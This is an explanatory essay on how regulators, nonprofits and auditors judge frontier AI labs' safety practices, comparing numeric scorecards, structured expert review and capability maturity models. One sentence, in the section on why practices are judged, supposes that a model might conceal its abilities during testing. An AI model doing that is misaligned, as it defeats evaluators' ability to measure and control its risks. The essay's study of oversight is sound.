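# Judging an AI Lab's Safety Practices: Numeric Indicators and Structured Expert Assessment

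## What an outside body is judging, and the two ways to judge it

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Regulators, auditors, independent evaluators and nonprofits increasingly want to check those decisions, and some recent laws call for such outside checks. An outside body can judge a lab's safety practices in two ways. The first is to break them down into indicators, which are defined items of evidence that someone counts, measures or rates, and then usually combine these into one composite score. The second is to have experts examine the lab's evidence and reasoning by a set procedure and give a verdict with written reasons. This is called structured qualitative assessment, and its most formal version is the review of a safety case, a structured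 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Much of the material for either method comes from a lab's safety framework, the published policy on how it will identify, measure, reduce and govern severe risks from its models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes these policies as working largely through if-then rules. The lab names possible harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets the level of model ability at which each becomes a real possibility. It then tests its models against that level and lists the safeguards it will need once a model reaches it. The policies usually also set red lines, beyond which the lab is supposed to stop until it has made the system safe. They also cover governance, including who makes decisions, who checks them and who is told about them. METR's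 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the timing of tests and the rules for changing the policy itself.

### One question, answered both ways

Suppose an outside body wants to know whether it can trust a lab to stop a release that the lab's own tests show to be dangerous.

The nonprofit SaferAI has scored companies on something very close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy of putting development on hold when its safeguards fall short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. On SaferAI's scale, 50% means "moderately addressed" with important gaps, so the answer is no, at least judging by what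 these companies had put in writing.

That comparison is quick to read and useful, but the four marks of 50% cover four quite different policies. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its highest capability threshold and didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, committed it to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about release. Meta would stop if its mitigations failed, but only for a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it counts only the danger a model adds to what existing tools already allow. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

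The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a useful example of written assessment because it puts reviewers' remarks beside their grades. Its outside reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Their remarks about pausing are harsher than their grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that the retreat by Anthropic, which has the best grade of the nine companies, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further in the web version, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do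 so".

The reviewers also had evidence sheets on who would make the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, the leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leadership. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and the chief executive makes the final decision, but the board must explicitly approve when the case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with rivals. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves releases. Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks name no particular decision-maker. xAI's also allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh risks found by a benchmark.

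An expert can write from this that OpenAI has a body whose job is to judge the safeguards and that the executives it advises can overrule it, which a letter grade can't convey. But written assessments are harder to compare. Ranking nine labs requires reading nine essays, and a change of tone from one year to the next may only reflect a change of author.

### Promise, practice, quality, risk

Part of the difficulty is that the question about stopping a release could be about any of four things:

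1. What the lab promises. Does a published policy commit it to hold back a model that fails its tests?
2. What the lab does. Does it run the tests before release, and has it ever held a model back?
3. How well it does it. Would the tests catch a dangerous model, and would the bad news reach someone with the power to act on it?
4. How much risk results. After all that, how likely is serious harm from the models this lab builds?

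These questions are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs normally publish those results. A lab may also do more than it chooses to publish.

One of Anthropic's safety practices existed but didn't work well. The company's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The gap bore on chemical and biological misuse, and according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the company hadn't noticed it earlier. An assessor who checked only whether Anthropic had a classifier could have answered yes in every one of those months.

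A lab's risk can also be low without good safety practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing reply as a "no" when summarising the results. METR's reviewers instead based their conclusion on later evaluations, including METR's own, and on the absence of any public report of the model automating research in a key field. The risk was therefore low because the model wasn't capable enough, which is little credit to anyone's risk management. A single score could not easily show that Anthropic's conclusion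 was sound but its argument was inadequate.

Some assessors judge these objects separately. Alaga and colleagues would give separate grades for whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the lab followed it, whether the lab will follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. The Future of Life Institute has separate domains for published frameworks, "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and demonstrated outcomes such as benchmark results, but its overall grade averages across all of them. Some rankings look contradictory because the assessors judged different things. SaferAI's team gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI was marking explicit commitments in one document, while the institute's index also covers testing, research output and much else.

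### Why anyone judges practices

An outside body most wants to know about risk, and an accident record is a poor guide to risk when the accidents that matter are very rare. Suppose nine labs ran for ten years, or 90 lab-years in total, without a catastrophe. If each lab had the same independent chance *p* of a catastrophe each year, the probability of this record would be (1 − *p*)^90, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3.3%. At the usual 95% standard, then, the record could not rule out a yearly risk of 3.3% per lab, which across nine labs would mean a catastrophe every three or four years on average. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the models of year ten as if they were the same as those of year one.

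Aviation and other high-risk industries built up their safety practices partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can do the same, because some harms could be irreversible or global, a model's abilities may jump before safeguards exist, and a model might conceal its abilities during testing.

Assessors therefore judge practice maturity, meaning how far a safety practice is defined, carried out consistently, checked and improved, as opposed to merely announced. For example, a lab's practice for stopping a release is immature if it exists only as a sentence in a blog post. In a mature version, there is a written threshold, a named person has the authority to stop the release and receives the test results before the launch date, and somebody outside the launch team checks afterwards that these steps were followed. If they weren't, the lab changes the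 procedure. This approach relies on the idea that labs with mature practices run less risk. That is plausible, but Stelling and colleagues call the link between better frameworks and lower risk an assumption.

### Three kinds of number

A figure in one of these assessments may be a count or measurement, a rating, or a probability, and these can look similar.

A count or measurement records something that happened, such as a lab taking nine days to report an incident. Two people with the same logs and the same definition of "incident" should get the same figure. A rating is a grade an expert gives against a description, like SaferAI's 50% or the index's B-. A probability expresses how likely a claim is to be true, as when an assessor is 95% confident that a model can't help a novice build a weapon.

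The percent sign causes a good deal of confusion. SaferAI's 50% is a label for a short verbal description ("moderately addressed", with gaps), one of seven on a scale that runs 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 100. It doesn't mean that OpenAI has a 50% chance of halting, or that it has halted half the time. Nobody has shown that a 50% policy is twice as good as a 25% one, in the way that four days are twice as long as two, and anyone who averages such marks is assuming something similar. Probabilities can be tested in principle, since about one in twenty of the claims that an assessor holds with 95% confidence should turn out false, but there is no such test for a grade like B-.

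Lab scorecards rely mostly on ratings, which are expert judgments written as numbers. SaferAI's team admits that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about it. The index's reviewers had no fixed weights within a domain, so they decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. An outside body choosing between numbers and judgment is therefore often choosing how to structure, record and combine judgment.

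SaferAI's researchers split their assessment into 65 small questions and published the quotations and reasoning behind each of 780 marks. The Future of Life Institute asked its reviewers for one grade per company in each domain they covered, averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Alaga and colleagues suggest, among other methods, a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, meet to discuss their reasons, and may then revise their grades. METR's reviewers restated Anthropic's argument and then said where it failed, without giving a grade. In some respects SaferAI's numbers are easier to dispute than an essay, since anyone who disagrees with a mark can look up the passage it is based on.

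### Some terms from measurement

A lagging indicator records failure after the event, such as the number of serious incidents last year. A leading indicator should change before a failure, such as the share of planned safety tests that a lab finished before its last launch. Because severe accidents are so rare, judging labs relies heavily on leading indicators. METR asked Anthropic to use more of them in tracking AI progress.

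Reliability is the extent to which different assessors, given the same evidence, reach the same verdict. If one reviewer gives a release procedure a B and another gives it a D, reliability is poor. Validity is the extent to which a verdict reflects what the assessor wants to measure, in this case how well a lab manages risk. If labs with eloquent policies score well even though they overrule their safety staff, validity is poor, however closely the reviewers agree. A count of the words in each safety framework would be almost perfectly reliable but would give a regulator almost no information about how well the lab manages risk. Essays need both properties as much as scores do, though it is harder to notice when an essay lacks them.

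Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A lab can improve its figure for "days to report an incident" by reporting faster or by classing fewer events as incidents. The second is gaming, which improves the verdict without improving the practice. Stelling and colleagues see this danger in their own work, because publicly scoring commitments may encourage companies to make strong ones mainly for their reputation. Written assessment can be gamed too, because a lab can learn which arguments its reviewers like.

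### What outsiders get to see

Most assessments of labs rely on public documents such as frameworks, model cards, research papers and news reports. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it must take official reports as truthful and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It didn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft because companies so rarely disclose this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that public material seldom gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. However, the blogger TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's August report revealed a lot the company had no duty to disclose, some of it alarming. TheZvi took this as mildly good news, presuming that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst, but readers of public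 documents have no way to test that presumption.

Survey answers provide a little more detail. The Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions about topics such as whistleblowing, the internal use of new models, and the financial ties between a lab and its outside testers. Asking every company the same questions makes the answers easier to compare, but they are voluntary and are still the company's own account. Five of the nine companies replied. xAI did not, although it had replied for earlier editions.

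Internal records and interviews give the deepest level of access. For an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR read the unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in previous evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to routinely have governance records, staff interviews and details of training. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them, and at the top level they could rule out serious deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible.

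How well an assessor can answer the question about stopping a release depends heavily on this access. A public framework shows who has the authority to block a release, and an assessor can use a survey to ask whether anyone ever has. But the assessor needs to read the minutes and talk to the people who were at the meeting to learn what the tests found, what the advisers recommended and who overruled them.

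## How AI lab scorecards turn evidence into numbers

Anyone who builds a scorecard from a lab's public documents has to decide what to look for, how to score what they find, how much weight to give each score and how to combine the scores. Any of these decisions can change the labs' ranking even if no lab has changed its practices. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute made these decisions very differently.

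### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI now rates companies only on their safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes that first system, which graded companies out of five. All of them scored far below 4, the grade that would count as strong. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence for three reasons. First, a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Second, larger companies publish more, which gives them more chances to score. Third, model cards vary a lot in detail, even within one company.

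The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification** is about how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** is about how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is near that limit.
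- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards, including security against theft, protection against misuse, and monitoring after release.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who checks them and what the public gets to see.

For the second dimension, SaferAI wants each framework to pair a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, with a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the company should pause.

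For example, one criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk. The marker checks for a clear statement of the most risk the company will accept, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, a number of deaths for biological weapons, or a described scenario. The marker then gives a mark, explains it, and suggests an improvement. Many frameworks define tolerance with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could check, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerances.

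The marks themselves have these meanings, in shortened form:

| Mark | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

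The steps are smaller at the two ends of the scale because the team thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention needs more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Firm language such as "we will" also scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider".

Several of the full descriptions refer to implementation, with "partial implementation" at 50% and "exemplary" implementation at 100%, although the markers saw only the text of a policy. In its article on the ratings, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Semafor told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. A reader could easily conclude that SaferAI had checked what the companies do.

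One researcher gave the first marks for three of the dimensions and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for consistency. The 780 marks therefore come from one small team, which had also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this involvement and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check whether it marked G42 generously.

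The team scores each dimension by averaging its criteria, weighted by how important the team considers each one. Each of the four dimensions then counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. In governance the ceiling is 75%, while the median company scores 20% and Anthropic, the leader, scores 49%. Most companies could therefore raise their governance scores by adopting competitors' practices. In risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 28%. OpenAI already scores that much, so it would gain almost nothing from adopting competitors' practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, but may still need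 to invent methods for analysing AI risk.

All these scores predate February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34%. The Future of Life Institute lists SaferAI's ratings as updated in July 2026, so the scores here describe the older frameworks and shouldn't be treated as current.

### The Future of Life Institute's panel

For the AI Safety Index, the institute's staff collect the evidence and outside experts grade it. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Each indicator is a heading on an evidence sheet and isn't graded separately. Each of the seven reviewers grades only the domains that fit their expertise.

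The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages them first within each domain and then across the six domains. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while Mistral came last of the nine companies with 0.33.

Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence. An expert can therefore treat one serious omission as decisive, where a fixed formula might let many minor strengths outweigh it. This discretion also makes the grade hard to explain. None of the nine companies had tested the flagship models under review with a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". The best grade in risk assessment was a C+, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much of the shortfall was due to the missing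 trials.

The domains themselves, by contrast, have fixed and equal weights. Information sharing counts for a sixth of the total, as does existential safety, which covers how companies prepare for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The ten information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Anthropic has a B+ in information sharing and a D+ in existential safety, and the higher grade offsets the lower one when the domains are averaged.

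Converting the average back into a letter also means that a tiny change in score can change a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. The 2026 edition gave it 2.28, which is a C because C+ starts at 2.3, although the report's text still lists a C+. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company by one step, such as from a B- to a C+, the domain score falls by about 0.1 and the overall score by less than 0.02. Two such changes would account for OpenAI's drop. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel had a new member, which may also have contributed. It is much harder to explain xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 in these ways.

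Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, a reader can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer chose C or that half chose B and half chose D. In the second case, a regulator who saw only the average would miss that experts disagree about the company. Publishing the range of grades without names would mostly solve this problem.

### Yes-or-no questions about transparency

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by asking only yes-or-no questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 such items. Each satisfied item is worth one point, so the only weighting decision is to count all items equally. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was just under 41.

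The items measure disclosure. One covers whether the developer discloses its risk thresholds, and another covers whether an internal or external body reviews core issues before a model's release. Going by those short definitions, a company could earn the first point with thresholds that are far too high, and the second by describing a committee that its executives can ignore. If a cloud provider holds the figures on energy use, the developer can even earn that point without having them, by saying so and naming the provider. These rules suit an index of transparency, but an outside body shouldn't use it as an index of safety.

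Yes-or-no items also need less interpretation than a seven-step scale, though two independent scorers still disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 decisions and had to discuss them. The search for evidence may be a larger source of error. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. The team also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, but missed information that they had found on 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check its work. The team then sent every company its provisional score. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

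Some of that increase is new disclosure, which the index is meant to encourage, and some is evidence that the first search missed. An assessor who relies on a single search of public documents will therefore probably mark some companies down for not disclosing information they had already published.

### Grades without a total

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric for grading safety frameworks in 2024, when only four companies had published such frameworks. They proposed it for others to use and tried it out only on imaginary frameworks. Its seven criteria cover effectiveness (credibility and robustness to surprises), adherence (feasibility, compliance, and whether the people responsible have the resources and autonomy to do their jobs), and assurance (transparency and external scrutiny). Graders give each criterion a grade from A to F, with 21 indicators to guide their thinking. An A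 means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the effort clearly matches the stakes.

The paper suggests three ways to collect the grades:

- In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion, and the organiser reports the average. This is the cheapest method, but a rigid form leaves little room for discussion.
- In a Delphi study, the experts fill in the same survey, then see the combined grades with anonymous summaries of everyone's reasons before they discuss and revise them. The organiser can repeat the rounds, though agreement isn't required. The discussion exposes graders to arguments they hadn't considered, but they may drift towards the most prominent expert in the room instead of the best argument.
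- In an audit, the graders see confidential material, interview staff and may watch safety tests. Alaga and colleagues consider this most useful for credibility, feasibility, compliance and the position of the staff, since much of the evidence on those is inside the company. It takes longest, and it fails if the company won't cooperate.

Whichever method an outside body picks, Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They imagine a framework that gets Fs for credibility and robustness and As on the other five criteria. The company would follow the framework faithfully and explain it well, but the framework wouldn't keep anyone safe. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the seven grades average 20 ÷ 7, or about 2.9. That would be a B- on the Future of Life Institute's scale, higher than any company's overall grade in Summer 2026.

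Alaga and colleagues recognise that readers will average the grades in their heads anyway, so they offer a possible formula that multiplies effectiveness, adherence and assurance. A zero for effectiveness makes the total zero, as it would for the imaginary framework. The formula also gives each factor a weight, but the weights can't affect the ranking because they multiply together into one constant that is the same for every company. To make effectiveness matter more, an assessor would have to raise it to a power, such as by squaring it.

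### Meta and Google DeepMind

Two companies close together in SaferAI's ranking show how much the weights can matter.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |
| Total with equal weights | 21.25% | 20.25% |
| Total with risk treatment at 40% and the rest at 20% each | 21.0% | 21.6% |

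With equal weights, Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. If an assessor thinks safeguards matter most and gives risk treatment 40% of the total and each of the others 20%, Meta's score becomes 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0, and Google DeepMind's becomes 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 11) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.6. The new weights put Google DeepMind ahead, although neither company's policy has changed.

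The order changes once risk treatment has more than about 34% of the weight. Either choice is defensible, because safeguards stop attacks, but a company that has misjudged its risks may build the wrong ones. There is no accident record that could show which weights predict safety better. The 0.6-point gap could also come from rounding, since SaferAI publishes the dimension scores as whole percentages.

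Small differences in marking would have the same effect. If all 65 criteria counted equally, which they don't quite, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total. Three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead, and SaferAI admits that the boundary between those two marks is blurred.

No set of weights could put either company above OpenAI, though, because OpenAI scores higher than both in all four dimensions. But OpenAI's second place behind Anthropic does depend on the weights. With 40% on risk identification and 20% on each of the other three dimensions, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33.0 to 32.6. Anyone relying on a ranking should therefore first check whether one company is ahead on every component, because otherwise the order depends partly on the choice of weights.

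Other scorecards put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% in July 2025. It uses seven categories with unequal weights, from 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning. The Future of Life Institute gave them 2.01 and 1.32 in Summer 2026. Google DeepMind leads in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the institute's domains, so changing the weights on either scorecard could not put Meta ahead, and the disagreement with SaferAI must have another cause.

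Stelling and colleagues say they focused on explicit commitments, and Meta's framework has more of these than Google DeepMind's in two areas. Meta commits to building threat scenarios and tracing how each could lead to catastrophe, which earned it 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve. It also gives more detail on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

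The wider scope of the other scorecards explains a good part of the gap with AI Lab Watch, whose category for boosting safety research provides nearly 8 of Google DeepMind's 21 points and about 4 of Meta's 5. Scope explains less of the gap with the AI Safety Index, because one of the index's domains covers only safety frameworks and uses SaferAI's indicators. In Summer 2026 the institute also gave its reviewers evidence from SaferAI's team, and they still graded Google DeepMind slightly higher, with a C to Meta's C-. The December 2025 edition, which was closer in time to SaferAI's assessment, put the two companies further apart, at C+ and D+.

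Some of this may be due to new versions of the policies. But SaferAI checked whether the commitments were there, while the panel was also free to judge their quality, and the reviewers' comments suggest that it did. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with a sound way of matching security levels to risks. They praised Meta's threat modelling but criticised its framework for covering chemical and biological risks inadequately and leaving thresholds undisclosed.

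### Lessons from corporate ratings

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. An early version of the best-known study of these ratings compared five agencies and found an average correlation of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship. One agency could therefore rate a company as responsible while another rated it as mediocre.

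Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the disagreement among six agencies to three sources. They sorted all the agencies' indicators into one set of categories so that they could separate differences in which attributes the agencies included (scope) from differences in how they assessed the same attributes (measurement). Scope accounted for 38% of the disagreement, measurement for 56%, and weights for only 6%.

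The comparison of Meta and Google DeepMind fits this pattern. The scorecards disagree because they differ in scope and measurement, and weights matter mainly when two companies have nearly equal scores. The comparison covers only one pair of companies on three scorecards, so it can't show that the same percentages hold for AI. But a regulator who wants to know why two scorecards disagree should probably start by comparing how they score the same practice, and look at the weights last.

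Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories. An agency that admires a company may score it generously on both water use and labour conditions when the evidence is unclear. AI scorecards have the same weakness. A reviewer's trust in Anthropic, or distrust of Meta, affects how they read every evidence sheet that names the company. Outsiders can look for this effect to some extent in SaferAI's published reasons, but they have very little to go on with the institute's confidential grades. Marking every company on one criterion before moving on to the next might help, as it does when teachers mark exams.

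Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores are noisy but still contain a useful signal, especially about how they relate to stock returns. But they oppose making all the agencies use one standard rating, because this would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. The same argument supports keeping several AI scorecards, provided readers know what each one covers.

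### What the makers want from scores

The people who make these scorecards mainly want to change what companies do. They argue, among other things, that comparing companies shows what is possible. Stelling and colleagues note that if one company has committed to outside audits, its competitors will find it harder to call doing the same impractical. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence made a similar case for its scorecard before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, hoping to encourage a "race to the top". It put its scores in an open spreadsheet so readers could change them and see how the totals changed.

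Percentages are only comparable within one scorecard, because scorecards can measure companies against different standards. The centre found that no company met more than 82% of the 42 best practices in a British government document. SaferAI deliberately chose a standard based on industries with decades of experience, and its top score was 34%.

Scores should also make it possible to track companies over time. SaferAI found one significant change by closely reading xAI's successive documents. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, then released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity abilities exceeded them. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds, which is clear only when the two versions are compared.

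Tracking a total score over time is harder, because scorecard makers keep improving their methods. The average on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The team deliberately made some of them stricter, and the group of companies also changed. Some of the decline is certainly real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. But the 17-point fall reflects changes in the index as well as changes in what companies did. Comparing the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, though it would cover only a small part of the index.

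The scorecard makers' claim that their scorecards find specific gaps is the easiest to defend. SaferAI's median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies it rates score 0% on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommend that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The overall score adds little to these findings. A company could act on them within a month, and a regulator could ask why if it didn't.

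Public pressure is supposed to make companies act, and the transparency index provides some evidence that it can. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the reports they prepared for the index. But only seven companies agreed to prepare reports in 2025, down from 14. The index also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies can also raise their scores without improving their practices, and yes-or-no items leave more room for this than their designers want.

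SaferAI acknowledges that its scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could get good marks for defining thresholds that a model would reach only once it was already dangerous, or for promising audits by people with no expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score is still informative, because companies should publish these commitments and a framework without them probably describes inadequate risk management. They accept, though, that a careful company with a terse policy could score below a careless one with a detailed policy. An outside body can therefore question companies that score low and check the promises of those that score high.

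The Future of Life Institute also has no way to verify what companies report about themselves. Its reviewers partly make up for this with news reports and court cases. For example, they considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They could do this only because the dispute had become public. If a company's employees had stayed silent, the reviewers would have had little more than its policy to grade.

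## Maturity levels: what they certify and what they miss

Scorecards built from public documents can't show whether a lab follows its own policy. The software industry has worked on that problem for decades, using capability maturity models. Assessors visit a company, read project records, interview staff and rate the company at one of five levels.

### From defence contracts to five levels

In 1986, when many organisations' projects ran very late and cost twice what they had planned, the US government asked for a way to assess its software contractors. The Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, took on the work with help from the Mitre Corporation. Watts Humphrey brought in a framework from IBM, and in 1987 the institute released a short description and a questionnaire. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*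 (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) set out a fuller version, usually called the CMM. CMMI replaced it in 2002 and kept its five maturity levels.

Paulk and colleagues start from the observation that a disorganised company can still produce excellent software. It does so through the heroic efforts of a few people, though, and can't count on repeating the success once they leave. The levels describe how far a company has moved away from depending on them. The CMM doesn't cover AI, but its levels could apply to a lab's tests for dangerous abilities roughly like this:

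| Level | What the CMM looks for | What testing might look like at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Few defined processes; success depends on individuals | Two keen researchers test the model if they have time before launch |
| 2. Repeatable | Plans, tracking and basic controls on each project | Every launch has a test plan, a responsible manager and a record of results, but teams may work differently |
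| 3. Defined | One documented process for the whole organisation, with training, which projects adapt | All teams follow one procedure that sets when testing starts, who reviews it and when it is finished |
| 4. Managed | Numerical goals and limits for both process and product | The lab tracks how much results vary between runs and how often its tests miss an ability that someone finds later |
| 5. Optimizing | Continuous improvement using those numbers | The lab traces each miss to its cause, tries out better tests and spreads them to every team |

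The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most when a launch is running late. Paulk and colleagues write that level 1 projects typically abandon their planned procedures in a crisis. A level 1 lab might test one model well and barely test the next because a competitor has just released its own.

Even a level 5 lab could be running the wrong tests. Its testers might never give the model the tools a real attacker would have. The lab could document these tests, train people to run them and get consistent results, and still not learn what the model can do until somebody outside the lab found out.

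The institute also had little evidence for the top two levels when it published them. Paulk and colleagues call these levels "relatively unknown territory" and say they defined them from a few software examples and by analogy with other industries. They expected a company to take several years to get from level 1 to level 2 and about two years for each later step. At that pace, a lab starting at level 1 today would need most of a decade to reach level 5 and would train many generations of models in that time.

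These maturity levels are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. An audit at the second assurance level takes months and draws on staff interviews and unredacted safety cases. The auditors could well conclude, with moderate assurance, that a lab's testing is at maturity level 1.

### An appraisal, step by step

Under the CMM, an appraisal goes like this:

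1. **Scope.** The people arranging the appraisal decide what counts as the organisation, which could be a division, a site or a product line. They also choose a sample of its projects.
2. **Team.** They pick experienced software professionals and train them in the model and the appraisal method.
3. **Questionnaire.** Representatives of the site answer questions about its practices, and the team uses the answers to decide where to look harder.
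4. **Visit.** The team interviews staff and reads documents to learn how people actually work.
5. **Judgment.** The team decides whether the site meets the goals of each "key process area", a group of related practices such as project planning or peer review.
6. **Results.** The team lists strengths and weaknesses and draws up a profile of the areas that the site has and hasn't satisfied.

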